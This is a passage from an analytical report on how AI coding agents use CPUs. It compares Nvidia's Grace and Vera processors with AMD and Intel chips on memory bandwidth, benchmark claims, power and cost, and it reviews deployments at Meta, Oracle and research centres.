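The saving on a whole task is smaller still. If the CPU side takes 39 percent of the time, as tools did in the coding tests by Choi and colleagues, more than doubling the clock speed shortens the whole task by about 5 percent. Competing processors rarely differ that much in clock speed. A more realistic increase, from 4.5 to 5.5 GHz, shortened the median CPU-side time by about 4 percent.

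Some cores are faster than others at the same clock speed because they complete more work per cycle or have larger caches. Cache, which is fast memory close to the cores, may be important here. In a profile of one run, the processor may have been waiting for cache in 18.1 percent of its cycles, and for memory bandwidth in only 6.1 percent. Adiletta and colleagues treat this as a lead to investigate, since the profile also covered sandbox setup.

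### What this means for a chip sold on bandwidth

Nvidia promotes Vera for both its fast cores and its high memory bandwidth. The experiments with one agent give modest support to the case for fast cores and almost none to the case for high bandwidth. Halving the memory's data rate halved its bandwidth and added about 25 nanoseconds to each access, yet the median task took almost the same time. A buyer who runs one coding agent on a desktop computer has little reason to pay for extra memory bandwidth.

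Thousands of agents on one server would have to share its memory bandwidth. The desktop's two memory modules could in theory move about 38 gigabytes a second even at the slower setting, and a single agent had all of it. If hundreds of server cores are compiling programs or searching files at once, each may get only a small part of the total, so bandwidth could limit their speed even though it made no difference to the single agent.

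The tests with eight agents show the beginning of this effect. Each agent had its own core, but the median task took 13.4 seconds, compared with 11.1 seconds for one agent on one core. The shared parts of the chip also mattered more. The gain of 1.15 from a higher uncore frequency is hard to interpret because it compares runs with different numbers of threads per core. When both runs use the same number of threads per core, the paper's medians give gains of about 1.10 and 1.18.

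Shared memory is only one possible explanation. All eight agents used the same copy of vLLM, which ran on the same eight cores, and they may also have competed for the disk. This could also explain why core frequency mattered more, with *f* rising to about 47 percent.

Adiletta and colleagues varied the memory's data rate only with one agent, so nobody has tested the case that matters most for Vera, in which many agents share a large server's memory. They used one model, one set of coding tasks, and a desktop processor with higher clock speeds than server chips. Their results give reason to doubt claims that more bandwidth helps a single agent, but they can't show whether it helps a rack.

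### When sandboxes share cores

Chang and colleagues tested whether sandboxes slow each other down when they share CPUs on a larger machine. They ran the same software installation task in eight Codex sandboxes at once, either giving each sandbox its own 16 CPUs or letting all eight share the same 128. The task took an average of 54 seconds with separate CPUs and 66 seconds, or 22% longer, with shared CPUs.

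Both tests used 128 CPUs, so a lack of cores can't explain the difference. The sandboxes could have slowed one another by moving between cores, by pushing each other's data out of the cache, or by competing for memory bandwidth. Chang and colleagues say they would need measurements from the processor's internal counters to identify the cause. If the cause was memory bandwidth, the result supports Nvidia's case for Vera, but if the operating system was moving sandboxes between cores inefficiently, better scheduling might fix the problem on any CPU.

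Adiletta and colleagues also found that agents finished sooner with separate cores. However, an operator who reserves cores for every agent needs far more of them. Chang and colleagues analyzed one day of records from a coding service and found that the median session spent only 20 percent of its lifetime running the model or tools. For most services, accepting slower tools is probably cheaper than leaving so many cores idle. An operator could also reserve cores only while a tool is running.

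### The cost of extra CPUs in money and power

Chung and colleagues argue that extra CPU cores are very cheap compared with GPUs. In their example, adding 16 vCPUs to a cloud server with eight H100s raises its hourly price of $55.04 by $0.80, or about 1.5 percent. Sixteen vCPUs is only two per GPU, which might relieve a shortage on the host but wouldn't run many tools.

The earlier worked examples for agents' tools came to 14 or 35 cores per GPU. At the same price of $0.05 per vCPU per hour, and counting one vCPU as one core, 14 cores would add about 10 percent to the cost of the server and 35 would add about 25 percent. At that scale the cost of the extra CPUs is no longer negligible, though they may still be worth buying.

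CPUs also use power, which matters when a data center can't get more electricity. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured a server with two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and two 48-core Intel CPUs. The GPUs drew 55 to 59 percent of the power across coding, mathematics and ordinary chat. During coding by an agent, the server's 1,406 watts divided as follows:

| Component | Power | Share |
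|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs | 785 W | 55.9% |
| Two CPUs | 333 W | 23.7% |
| Memory | 14 W | 1.0% |
| Fans, power conversion and other parts | 274 W | 19.5% |

The CPUs drew about 3.5 watts per core. At that rate, 14 more cores per GPU would need about 49 watts, and 35 would need about 121 watts, before any extra cooling. Each GPU in this server drew an average of 393 watts, so 35 cores would use almost a third as much power as a GPU. The proportion would be lower for Nvidia's largest data center GPUs, which draw much more. If a site has already reached its power limit, power for additional CPUs has to be taken from other equipment, and the CPUs are worth adding only if they raise the output of the remaining GPUs enough to compensate.

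CPU power stayed at about 340 watts whether the server received one chat request a second or 16. Extra CPUs could therefore add substantially to a site's power use even when agents have little for them to do. But the server was running vLLM, whose processes keep checking for instructions while they wait, which may have kept CPU power high. Luo and colleagues didn't test a separate CPU server for tools, which might draw much less power when idle.

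Their power readings also suggest how long the GPUs waited for tools. GPU power was around 800 watts while the model ran and around 150 watts during tool calls. The 785-watt average is possible only if the model was running nearly all the time, probably more than 90 percent of it. The GPUs seem to have waited very little, even though only one agent was using the server and they sat idle during its tool calls. Tool calls took a small share of the time because the test used a 27-billion-parameter model that reasoned at length before acting. The study covered only one server and one model, so it can't show how common this is.

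### Reducing the wait with software

Operators can also reduce delays by making better use of the CPUs they have. Choi and colleagues divided six cores among three kinds of agents. Compared with giving each kind two cores, moving one core from web search to document search and limiting how many document searches ran at once cut the average response time by 32 percent. Web searches became 28 percent slower, a fairly small loss because they had used little CPU time to begin with.

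*SpecBox* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the delay in starting a sandbox. Most of the 32 tool environments measured in the paper took two to four seconds to start, and the slowest took nearly 20. Normally the system starts the sandbox only after the model has finished writing its tool call. An operator can avoid the delay by keeping every sandbox running, but this takes a lot of memory.

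SpecBox predicts which sandbox the agent will need and starts it while the model is still writing. It searches the text for words associated with particular tools, compares the text's meaning with descriptions of the tools, and starts a sandbox as soon as either method finds a match. It also records which tools tend to follow one another, so it can prepare for the next step while the current tool is running. It doesn't run anything in the new sandbox until the model makes the call, so a wrong prediction wastes resources but doesn't change any files.

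Zhang and colleagues tested SpecBox on a 16-core server with 200 recorded sequences of agent tasks. At 20 requests a second, 99 percent of sessions finished within 88.7 seconds with SpecBox, compared with 257.2 seconds when sandboxes started on demand. SpecBox's CPU use peaked at about 12.2 cores, compared with almost 16 both for starting on demand and for keeping everything running.

According to the paper, SpecBox also reduced peak memory by 45.9 percent compared with keeping every sandbox running. But the highest values reported, 49.4 gibibytes with SpecBox and 80.6 without, imply a reduction of about 39 percent. Some of the improvement came from SpecBox's other features, which reuse the results of similar earlier tool calls and move large files between programs more efficiently.

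SpecBox chose the wrong sandbox in 20 of 100 runs when a single matching word was enough to start one. Requiring two matching words reduced the errors to five runs, and requiring three reduced them to three runs but left less time to prepare. With the final method, 5 percent of calls still had to wait for a sandbox to start from scratch, compared with 45 percent for a version that combined the two signals into a single score.

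SpecBox has no record of past tools to use on an agent's first step. Zhang and colleagues also expect its predictions to be less accurate in long, open-ended work, because it considers only the current tool when it predicts the next one. Its method for moving large files works only when the agent software and the sandboxes are on the same machine, so it doesn't yet suit designs that put the CPUs for tools in separate racks.

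Coding agents may benefit less than these results suggest. The test agents switched among many tools, each with its own sandbox, while Codex and similar agents usually stay in one sandbox for a whole task. They wait for a sandbox to start only once, although Zheng and colleagues found that this wait can be long. Starting the sandbox early can hide the delay, but it can't shorten a long compilation or test run, which still needs CPU time.

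## The design of Grace and Vera and their benchmark results

Nvidia designed Vera to keep each core fast while all the others are busy, and accepted fewer cores than the largest AMD and Intel chips. Nvidia's own tests and outside tests both show that Vera has fast cores and very high memory bandwidth. The size of its lead over x86 chips is much less certain, with published figures ranging from 3 percent to a factor of six, depending on the workload, the rival chip, and whether the comparison is per core or per server.

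### The two chips side by side

| | Grace | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 72 (Arm's Neoverse V2) | 88 (Nvidia's Olympus) |
| Threads | 72 | 176 |
| Private second-level cache per core | 1 MB | 2 MB |
| Memory type | LPDDR5X | LPDDR5X |
| Maximum memory | 480 GB | 1.5 TB |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 546 GB/s | 1,229 GB/s |
| Peak bandwidth per core | 7.6 GB/s | 14 GB/s |
| Configurable power | 140–250 W, with memory | 250–450 W, plus up to about 50 W for memory |

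The Grace bandwidth figure is for the chips that Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith (2026), in *NVIDIA Vera*, compared with Vera at the University of Bristol. Each of Vera's Olympus cores can decode ten instructions per clock cycle. Grace's core sustains six of the smaller operations that processors break instructions into, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but Olympus is clearly the wider design. Nvidia says it executes 50 percent more instructions per cycle than Grace's core.

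Unlike Grace, Vera can run two threads on each core, using a method Nvidia calls Spatial Multithreading. When both threads are active, the core divides nearly all of its parts between them, so each thread has about half a core to itself. Intel's version divides some parts but lets either thread use any arithmetic unit that is free. Nvidia's method makes each thread's speed more predictable but lowers its maximum.

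In the Bristol tests, the second thread on each core made scientific applications 11 percent faster on average. One program that spends most of its time waiting for memory ran 1.91 times as fast, while another ran 0.61 times as fast because the two threads competed for the same cache. Vera's 176 threads are therefore not equivalent to 176 cores.

The chip designers' newsletter Chips and Cheese objected to the way Nvidia advertised this feature. In *NVIDIA’s Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose*, Cozma and Lam (2026) point out that Nvidia's white paper shows x86 cores switching back and forth between threads, when real x86 cores can execute operations from both threads in the same cycle. They still consider Olympus a very good core and think Nvidia didn't need to exaggerate.

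Some press coverage called Vera the first data center CPU with LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory developed for phones and laptops. That is wrong, because Grace already used it, and Nvidia itself describes Vera's memory system as "second-generation". What changed is the width of the connection. Both chips have 32 memory channels, but Vera's carry 32 bits at a time instead of 16, and they run slightly faster:

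9,600 million transfers per second × 4 bytes × 32 channels = 1,228.8 GB/s

1,228.8 GB/s ÷ 88 cores ≈ 14 GB/s per core

Moore and colleagues measured how much of this bandwidth programs can really use, with a standard test called STREAM:

| Chip | Cores | Measured bandwidth | Per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 1,088 GB/s | 12.4 GB/s |
| Nvidia Grace | 72 | 449 GB/s | 6.2 GB/s |
| Intel Xeon 6975P-C | 96 | 553 GB/s | 5.8 GB/s |
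| AMD EPYC 9R45 | 96 | 332 GB/s | 3.5 GB/s |

The Intel and AMD chips are versions made for Amazon's cloud. Intel sells other chips in the same Granite Rapids generation with more memory channels, so Vera's lead over the best x86 server is probably smaller than the table suggests, though it would still be large.

The memory also uses little power, though Nvidia's figures vary from under 30 watts in one post to under 40 in another and about 50 in the white paper. Nvidia puts conventional DDR5 memory at more than 100 watts. Even at 50 watts, the saving would be useful in a data center that is short of electricity.

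The design has drawbacks too. When a program reads scattered locations across more than 512 MiB of data, each access to main memory takes longer on Vera than on any of the other three chips. Cozma and Lam note that x86 servers can also take larger memory modules that are easier to replace.

### One large die instead of several small ones

All 88 of Vera's cores are on one die, a single piece of silicon. AMD and Intel instead join several smaller dies, called chiplets, in one package. Small dies are cheaper to make, partly because a manufacturing defect spoils less silicon, and joining them allows far more cores than would fit on a single die. AMD's Turin generation has up to 192 cores, and its successor, Venice, has up to 256.

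Buck told Tom's Hardware that Vera doesn't have 128 cores partly because Nvidia had "dedicated so much of the die area toward the fabric". Vera's coherency fabric, the on-chip network that connects the cores, caches and memory controllers, can carry 3.4 terabytes a second, almost three times the memory bandwidth. Buck said this lets every core reach every cache and memory controller at full speed.

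The Bristol team measured one effect of this choice by timing how long a core takes to read data that another core has just written. No pair of cores on Vera took longer than 77 nanoseconds. On the AMD chip, cores on the same eight-core die took about 27 nanoseconds, the fastest result, but cores on different dies took 130 to 244. On Intel's chip, which has three larger dies, cores on the same die took 45 to 61 nanoseconds, and each hop to another die added about 14.

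These delays matter when one program spreads over many cores that constantly exchange data. In Nvidia's test of PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by their links, 32 Vera cores did 29.3 times as much work as one core, while 32 cores of an AMD EPYC 9755 did just over 10 times as much. Results from Redpanda, which makes data-streaming software, fit this pattern. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU in Detail* reports that Vera moved data between cores more slowly than its rivals when Redpanda used few cores, but was well ahead at 64 cores.

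Agents in separate sandboxes have much less reason to exchange data. If each sandbox fits on one of AMD's eight-core dies, an operator can use scheduling software to keep it there, and it will rarely use the slow paths between dies. Vera's low delay between cores is therefore a good reason to run a large database on it, but a weak reason to choose it for thousands of small sandboxes.

Memory access is a better argument. Nvidia uses the term "chiplet tax" to mean that the cores on one small die can't use the chip's full memory bandwidth. In the Bristol tests, Vera reached 725.5 GB/s with only 12 cores active, or about 60 GB/s per core. Its total was 2.24 times that of the AMD chip and 3.41 times that of the Intel chip. The 14 GB/s per core in Nvidia's specifications is therefore an equal share when every core is busy, and a core can use much more when others are idle.

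It is unclear whether agents need that bandwidth, since halving it made almost no difference to the single agent that Adiletta and colleagues tested. In two of the studies above, coding agents used only 8 to 22 percent of a core on average. For work like that, an operator may prefer 192 slower cores to 88 faster ones. Vera suits agents whose tools do heavy computation and whose users are waiting for the result.

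### The rack of 256 CPUs

Nvidia's largest CPU-only product for agents is a liquid-cooled rack with 256 Vera chips, eight to a tray. Nvidia advertises a capacity of "more than 22,500" environments, or one for each of the rack's 22,528 cores. On its product page, it describes environments as "often mapped to dedicated CPU cores". The number of agents the rack can serve in practice depends on how much memory and CPU time they use.

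Nvidia recommends 200 terabytes of memory for the rack, which is almost 9 gigabytes per core. The coding agents that Zheng and colleagues measured needed 2 to 4 gigabytes at their peak, so the rack has enough memory for 50,000 to 100,000 of them. Even 100,000 agents would keep only about 59 percent of the cores busy if each used 13.2 percent of a core, the higher of the study's two averages. The rack could also be limited to far fewer than 22,500 agents, because disks or the network might become a bottleneck first, and heavy compilation jobs would need more than one core each.

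The processors alone would draw 64 kilowatts if the owner sets each one to 250 watts, or 115 kilowatts at 450 watts. Memory, network cards and other parts would add to that.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC* repeats Nvidia's claim that Vera offers four times the density per rack of traditional x86 CPUs. That depends on which rack Vera is compared with, as AMD's Helion holds 45 percent more cores than Nvidia's rack. HPE plans an even denser cabinet with up to 640 Vera chips, or 56,320 cores. Nvidia's 192-CPU rack for scientific computing has 16,896 cores and reuses the chassis, power distribution and cooling parts of its NVL72 GPU racks, so it should be easier to install beside them.

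### What Nvidia's speed claims compare

Nvidia and its partners have published several figures for Vera's lead over x86 chips, and they describe quite different things:

| Claim | Workload | Rival | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the performance | "Agentic sandbox" | Unnamed x86 CPU | Nvidia |
| 1.8 times as fast | Compiling code, running Python, analyzing code | Unnamed recent x86 CPU | Nvidia |
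| Up to 6 times lower latency | Real-time data streaming | AMD Turin and Intel Granite Rapids | Redpanda |
| 3 times as fast | Large database queries | "Leading" x86 server CPUs | Starburst |
| About 1.5 times as fast | Copying a code project and running its tests | Unnamed x86 CPU | Perplexity |
| 2.4 times the performance per watt | OpenFOAM, which simulates fluids | x86 CPUs | Nvidia |

Nvidia has also changed what it means by the 1.8 figure. In its May 31 release, it claimed "1.8x faster task completion". In July it claimed 1.8 times the sustained performance *per core*, and on its product page it says "up to" 1.8 times. These claims differ because a chip with faster cores can still finish less work in total if it has fewer of them.

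Nvidia's July white paper gives the most detail and includes results from SPEC CPU 2026, an industry-standard collection of programs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* (2026), Nvidia compared a server with two Vera chips to one with two AMD EPYC 9755 chips. It used the same compiler, GNU 15.2, for both and kept every thread busy. The programs mostly do integer work, such as compiling code, running Python and searching a database, so they are a reasonable stand-in for many agent tools.

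| | Two Vera | Two EPYC 9755 | Vera's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 176 | 256 | |
| Overall score | 925 | 898 | 3% |
| Score per core | 5.26 | 3.51 | 50% |

Both leads come from the same test. Nvidia's charts show the results per core, with leads of 70 or 80 percent on some programs, and the white paper gives the overall scores only at the end. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that performance per core on a fully loaded chip is what counts, because many sandboxes run at once while each agent waits for its own step. This is a fair point about how long an agent waits, but customers buy whole servers, and the two servers did almost the same amount of work on this test.

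Vera also has more power available per core, about 5.1 watts at its maximum setting of 450 watts, compared with 3.9 watts for the EPYC 9755, which is rated at 500 watts. Some of Vera's lead per core comes from dividing a similar amount of power among fewer cores.

ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU* criticized the choice of AMD's EPYC 9755, a balanced chip with a top speed of 4.1 GHz, as the rival. AMD sells versions with fewer cores that reach 5 GHz and versions with 192 cores, which would have been harder tests of speed per core and total work, respectively. ServeTheHome still expected Vera to lead per core after allowing for AMD's faster clock speeds.

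In official SPEC results with AMD's own compiler, servers with two EPYC 9755 chips score over 1,000, and servers with AMD's denser chips score over 1,200. The denser servers beat Nvidia's result for Vera by about 30 percent or more. Some of that lead comes from the compiler. Nvidia's unofficial result came from a pre-production machine, so Vera's score may improve.

The claim of "up to 6 times" is easy to misread. *NVIDIA Vera CPU Rolls Over Traditional x86 Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported a "6x performance gain" in agent workloads, but the only sixfold figure in Nvidia's July 7 post is for latency in Redpanda's streaming software. ServeTheHome says Vera's lead there is in "long-tail latencies", the delays of the slowest messages. Cutting those delays to a sixth doesn't mean that a server processes six times as many messages or runs an agent six times as fast. Nvidia gave Redpanda early access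 to Vera, and Redpanda plans to deploy it.

Perplexity's test is the closest to real agent work. The AI search company timed a coding job that its agents do every day. Vera finished about 1.5 times as fast as the x86 server and started groups of sandboxes up to 1.9 times as fast. If tools take 39 percent of an agent's time, as in the coding tests by Choi and colleagues, running them 1.5 times as fast shortens the whole task by 13 percent.

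### Performance per watt

In November, Nvidia claimed that Vera had 1.9 times the performance and 2.4 times the performance per watt of the x86 system, which implies that Vera drew about 21 percent less power. These figures are believable for OpenFOAM, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. Moore and colleagues found that Vera ran it 2.2 times as fast as Grace, close to the ratio of their memory bandwidths.

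OpenFOAM is close to a best case, however. Nvidia has also promised twice the performance per watt of x86 chips in general, and its own SPEC scores don't support that. If both chips ran at their rated power, the Vera server did about 14 percent more work per watt of processor power. Adding 50 watts per chip for Vera's memory and 100 for AMD's raises the advantage to about 24 percent. These are rough estimates because rated power can differ a lot from actual consumption, but both are far below the 100 percent advantage Nvidia promised.

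Nvidia also reports that the two-chip Grace Superchip searched a large graph more than twice as fast as a system with AMD's EPYC 9654, with three times the energy efficiency. By Nvidia's account, it was also more than twice as efficient at K-means clustering, a method of sorting data into groups. The EPYC 9654 belongs to the generation before Turin, so these results don't show how Grace compares with the x86 servers available in 2026.

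### AMD's reply

According to Wccftech, AMD responded by claiming that Turin beats Vera by a factor of 2.37 in agent workloads and that Venice extends the lead to more than 3.3. Three days after Nvidia published its white paper, *AMD exec was ‘very happy’ to see Nvidia‘s Vera performance results* (Roach, 2026) quoted an AMD executive as saying he had expected AMD to be ahead "by smaller numbers".

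AMD hadn't tested Vera, though. It says it took the Grace Superchip's results on six workloads and multiplied them by 1.63, the average gain from Grace to Vera in an outside test. This is a poor way to estimate performance on particular workloads because the gain varies. In the Bristol tests, it ranged from 1.43 for a materials program to 2.76 for a fluid simulation.

Core counts probably explain much of AMD's claimed lead. Its 192-core Turin chip has 2.18 times as many cores as Vera, and the 256-core Venice has 2.9 times as many. AMD has chosen a measure that suits chips with many cores, while Nvidia has chosen one that suits chips with fast cores.

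### Tests by outsiders

Michael Larabel of Phoronix, a website that tests hardware with Linux, ran some of the first public benchmarks of Vera in May. As Larabel (2026) explains in *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks*, Nvidia invited him to its headquarters to use one of its machines for one day. Nvidia limited the tests to its intended uses for the chip and didn't let him monitor power or clock speed. He ran programs he already used to test other servers, which makes the results more trustworthy than results from tests Nvidia wrote itself.

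Averaged over these tests, Vera was 10 percent faster than AMD's 64-core EPYC 9575F, 55 percent faster than Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, and 63 percent faster than Grace. Nvidia cited this in its May release as "the fastest overall performance across agentic workloads". But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU* notes that Vera wasn't the fastest in most of the individual tests. Very strong results in a few of them, including a database and a set of Java programs, raised its average.

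The EPYC 9575F is one of the fast AMD chips that Nvidia left out of its white paper. Vera's 10 percent lead came with 38 percent more cores, so AMD's chip did about 25 percent more work per core. That calculation is crude because some programs can't use every core, which favors the chip with fewer. The AMD chip was ahead per core in compiling one large program, while Vera was ahead in compiling the Linux kernel. Vera's cores are in the same class as AMD's fastest, but these tests don't show a 50 percent lead over them.

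In October, Phoronix tested a server with two Vera chips on scientific software, including OpenFOAM and the weather model WRF. ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026) lists the rivals as dual-chip servers using the EPYC 9575F, EPYC 9755 or Xeon 6980P. TweakPC's *NVIDIA* reports that Vera did especially well in work that needs a lot of memory bandwidth. Two of the rival servers had 256 cores, compared with the Vera server's 176, so this was a stricter test than one that compares individual cores.

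Tom's Hardware published its own tests late that month. In *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*, Roach (2026) tested a local Vera server rather than Oracle's new cloud service and found a "massive" lead in memory bandwidth over a server with two Xeon 6 chips. Two days later, *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center* added AMD's Turin to the comparison. Vera had the best results in Python, which many agent tools use. Roach doubted that any company could have designed a CPU for a change in demand that began only six months earlier, but he found that Nvidia's claims about Vera had substance.

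### The Bristol tests

In November, Moore and colleagues published the most detailed outside study. Nvidia lent them an engineering sample of Vera, limited to the equivalent of 450 watts, and explained the design to them at its headquarters. They used the Grace chips in Isambard 3, a supercomputer at their university, and rented the AMD and Intel machines from Amazon. They compared one chip of each kind, using the same compiler and open-source mathematical libraries.

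Vera was on average 2.13 times as fast as Grace on a set of standard scientific kernels, 2.41 times as fast on four small test programs, and 1.89 times as fast on six real applications. Intel's chip was 1.72 times as fast as Grace on the applications, so Vera was about 10 percent faster than Intel's chip there.

The results also show how Grace compares with newer x86 chips. Grace had 35 percent more memory bandwidth than the 96-core AMD chip. In CP2K, which simulates atoms, the AMD chip calculated forces only 3 percent faster than Grace, and the Intel chip 28 percent faster. Researchers had been testing Grace for scientific work since at least early 2024, when Banchelli and colleagues published an evaluation of the Superchip. Grace was already a strong choice for programs limited by memory, which fits Buck's statement that customers bought it for "data-rich operations".

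Several details limit the Bristol comparison. The team ran most of the tests only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Both x86 chips left much of their capacity unused in one arithmetic test, and the team couldn't find out why. In another test, the compiler chose a slower type of instruction for Intel's chip. On the other hand, the mathematical libraries weren't yet tuned for Vera.

At a supercomputing conference in November, Nvidia claimed that tuned software can make Vera up to 39 percent faster, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost*. Customers who move existing programs to Vera unchanged may therefore get less than Nvidia's best figures. x86 software has had decades of such tuning.

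### Where x86 chips win

Vera loses most clearly in programs that do a lot of arithmetic on data already close to the core. Each Olympus core has six vector units, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, but each unit is only 128 bits wide. AMD's are 512 bits wide, so each instruction handles four times as many numbers.

| Program | What it does | Winner | Lead over Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
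| miniBUDE | Predicts how two molecules fit together | AMD | 2.38 times |
| GROMACS | Simulates proteins and other molecules | Intel | 1.65 times |
| CASTEP | Calculates properties of materials | Intel | 1.64 times |
| NAS CG (large version) | Solves equations with scattered data | AMD | 1.22 times |

In the first three programs, the x86 chips gain from faster arithmetic or better-tuned software. In the large version of the NAS problem, memory address translation instead slowed Vera, taking up much of its time, but Vera beat AMD on a smaller version.

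Nvidia can reply that customers should run heavy arithmetic on its GPUs, and GROMACS and CASTEP both have GPU versions. The weakness therefore matters less in a data center full of GPUs than in a laboratory that wants CPU-only servers, or for an agent that writes and runs numerical code in a sandbox with no GPU. Nvidia's white paper contains no SPEC results for floating-point programs, where the weakness would probably show.

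x86 chips also win on total work for ordinary tasks when a customer can use very high core counts, as the official SPEC scores show. A cloud company that rents out small shares of a processor has little reason to switch, which agrees with Buck's own description of Vera as the wrong chip for that business.

### Venice and the missing tests

None of these tests included AMD's Venice, which was due to launch within days of Nvidia's July briefing. Phoronix, Tom's Hardware and the Bristol team all compared Vera with Turin and Granite Rapids, x86 chips that launched in 2024. AMD's figures for Venice are projections, and Moore and colleagues left Venice and Intel's next chip, Diamond Rapids, to future work. Vera's lead may therefore not last, and customers choosing servers for 2027 have no independent comparison of Vera with the newer x86 chips.

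Outsiders haven't published power measurements for Vera either, so Nvidia is the only source for its performance per watt. The benchmarks also leave out price. Vera costs about $5,000, according to a leak, while AMD's server chips average $1,325, so a 10 percent lead over one chip would be hard to justify on CPU cost alone. The real price difference is probably smaller, because AMD's average includes many models cheaper than the ones tested.

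Roach points out that no standard benchmark measures a CPU's effect on an agent's work from beginning to end. The tests of compiling code and running Python cover parts of that work, but they leave out the model, the network and the time spent waiting for other services. A better test would give the same large group of agents the same GPUs, change only the CPU servers that run their tools, and count the tasks finished per hour, per dollar and per kilowatt-hour. It would also measure how long the GPUs sit idle.

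## Who has deployed the servers and for what work

Meta is the largest known buyer of standalone Grace servers, and Nvidia says Meta uses them for databases and similar work rather than for agents. Companies that plan to buy Vera talk much more about agents, but in late 2026 most were still testing the chip or preparing to install it. Oracle was the furthest along, having offered standalone Vera servers for rent in its cloud since October.

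Nvidia's customer lists hide these differences. They put a company that has received one test server next to a company that plans to install many thousands of chips, and they rarely include quantities.

### Grace in research supercomputers

Research centers were early users of Grace without GPUs. The University of Bristol's Isambard 3 supercomputer, which provided the Grace results in the university's tests of Vera, has 384 Grace CPU Superchips. Los Alamos has 920 in its Venado system, alongside a larger number of modules with GPUs, and the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) has 256 in its Vista system. Scientists use these machines for simulations, many of which depend on memory bandwidth.

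With one Superchip per server, the three machines contain 1,560 standalone servers. That is less than 1 percent of 200,000, the lowest total that fits Buck's remark. Other centers have bought Grace too, but a research supercomputer usually has hundreds or a few thousand servers. If Buck's figure is right, companies must have bought nearly all the rest.

### Meta's Grace servers

Meta and Nvidia announced a multiyear partnership on February 17, 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta will deploy standalone Nvidia Grace CPUs in production*, Meta would run standalone Grace servers in its production data centers and use "millions" of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. It could also begin deploying Vera CPUs without GPUs on a large scale in 2027. The announcement did not include the number of Grace servers.

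The companies called this the first "large-scale Grace-only deployment". xpu.pub, which covers the processor industry, described Meta as Nvidia's first major customer for Grace as a server processor, years after Nvidia first promised to enter that market. Buck gave his total only five months later. Either Meta took a large share of those servers, perhaps starting before the announcement, or they went to many smaller buyers that Nvidia hasn't named. If Meta took most of them, the total is a poor guide to how many other companies want Grace.

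Buck told the news site The Register that Grace does twice as much work per watt on back-end tasks such as databases, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia lands massive Meta deal and pushes into CPU market*. Back-end work is processing that users never see directly. Tom's Hardware reported "up to" twice the performance per watt, and only on certain workloads.

Meta's own post, reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *Meta and Nvidia Announce Long-Term Infrastructure Partnership* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Meta promises "substantial improvements in performance per watt" from Nvidia's technology as a whole, but gives no figure and doesn't mention Grace by name. The doubling is therefore Nvidia's claim about Meta's results.

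A Grace Superchip and its memory draw up to 500 watts. If Grace is twice as efficient, as claimed, the same work would otherwise take 1,000 watts. With 100,000 such servers running at full power, Meta would save 50 megawatts, which it could use for GPUs. But in his quoted remarks, Buck doesn't identify the processor he was comparing Grace with. If it was in an old x86 server that Meta was about to replace anyway, a new x86 server would also have saved some of that power.

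### Why Meta's purchase says little about agents

In July, Buck described standalone Grace servers as machines for "backend, data-rich operations", which fits what he said about Meta in February. Meta's post also says the partnership will support its "core business", and in it Huang talks about Meta's personalization and recommendation systems. Those systems choose posts and advertisements for billions of people, and they need a lot of data processing even when no one uses an agent.

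xpu.pub suggests other reasons for the purchase that have nothing to do with agents. Intel was short of manufacturing capacity in early 2026, so Grace may simply have helped Meta fill delayed orders for server processors. Meta may also have wanted experience with Arm chips before designing its own or installing Vera on a large scale. If the shortage was the main reason, the sale is weak evidence even for the more modest claim that Meta preferred Nvidia's CPU.

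Futurum Group's *Will NVIDIA's Meta Deal Ignite a CPU Supercycle?* connects the deal to agents more directly, citing Meta's acquisition of Manus, which makes AI agents, and the virtual sandboxes those agents need. That is a plausible reason for Meta to buy more CPUs, but it doesn't explain the Grace servers in particular very well, because Nvidia said they were used for databases even though it had a strong incentive to mention agents.

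Grace sales show that at least one very large company wanted Nvidia CPUs without GPUs, but they provide little evidence about how many CPUs agents need.

### Meta's purchases from Amazon and AMD

In April 2026, Meta said it needed CPUs for agents, but it was announcing a deal with Amazon. According to Amazon's *Meta signs agreement with AWS to power agentic AI*, Meta will start with "tens of millions" of cores on Graviton, the Arm processor Amazon designs for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, said Graviton would run "the CPU-intensive workloads behind agentic AI". He also called diversifying Meta's sources of computing "a strategic imperative".

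One Graviton agreement starts at "tens of millions" of cores, which means at least 20 million, or about as many as 139,000 two-chip Grace servers contain. That is close to the low end of the "hundreds of thousands" of servers Buck said Nvidia had shipped in total, though the comparison is rough because cores differ in speed.

This is better evidence of demand from agents than the Grace deal, because a Meta executive said what the chips would be used for. Amazon has its own reasons to emphasize agents, though, and its announcement says the chips will run "various workloads" at Meta. The deal also shows that a company that already buys Nvidia CPUs can need far more CPUs for agents and buy them from another supplier.

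AMD is a third supplier to Meta. The two companies agreed on up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and shipments for the first gigawatt are expected to begin in the second half of 2026. AMD says the companies will also align their plans for CPUs.

Meta and Nvidia expanded their collaboration in October, which a release from Nvidia (2026) presented as a response to popular demand for useful agents. Meta committed to using more Vera Rubin systems and Vera CPUs, while Nvidia put $3 billion into Meta's share offering, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026), a page that also carried news of the Meta deal. Nvidia's investment makes the commitment slightly weaker evidence of independent demand. But Meta planned to spend as much as $135 billion in 2026, so $3 billion is unlikely to have decided which processors it bought.

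### From one test server to an order for Vera

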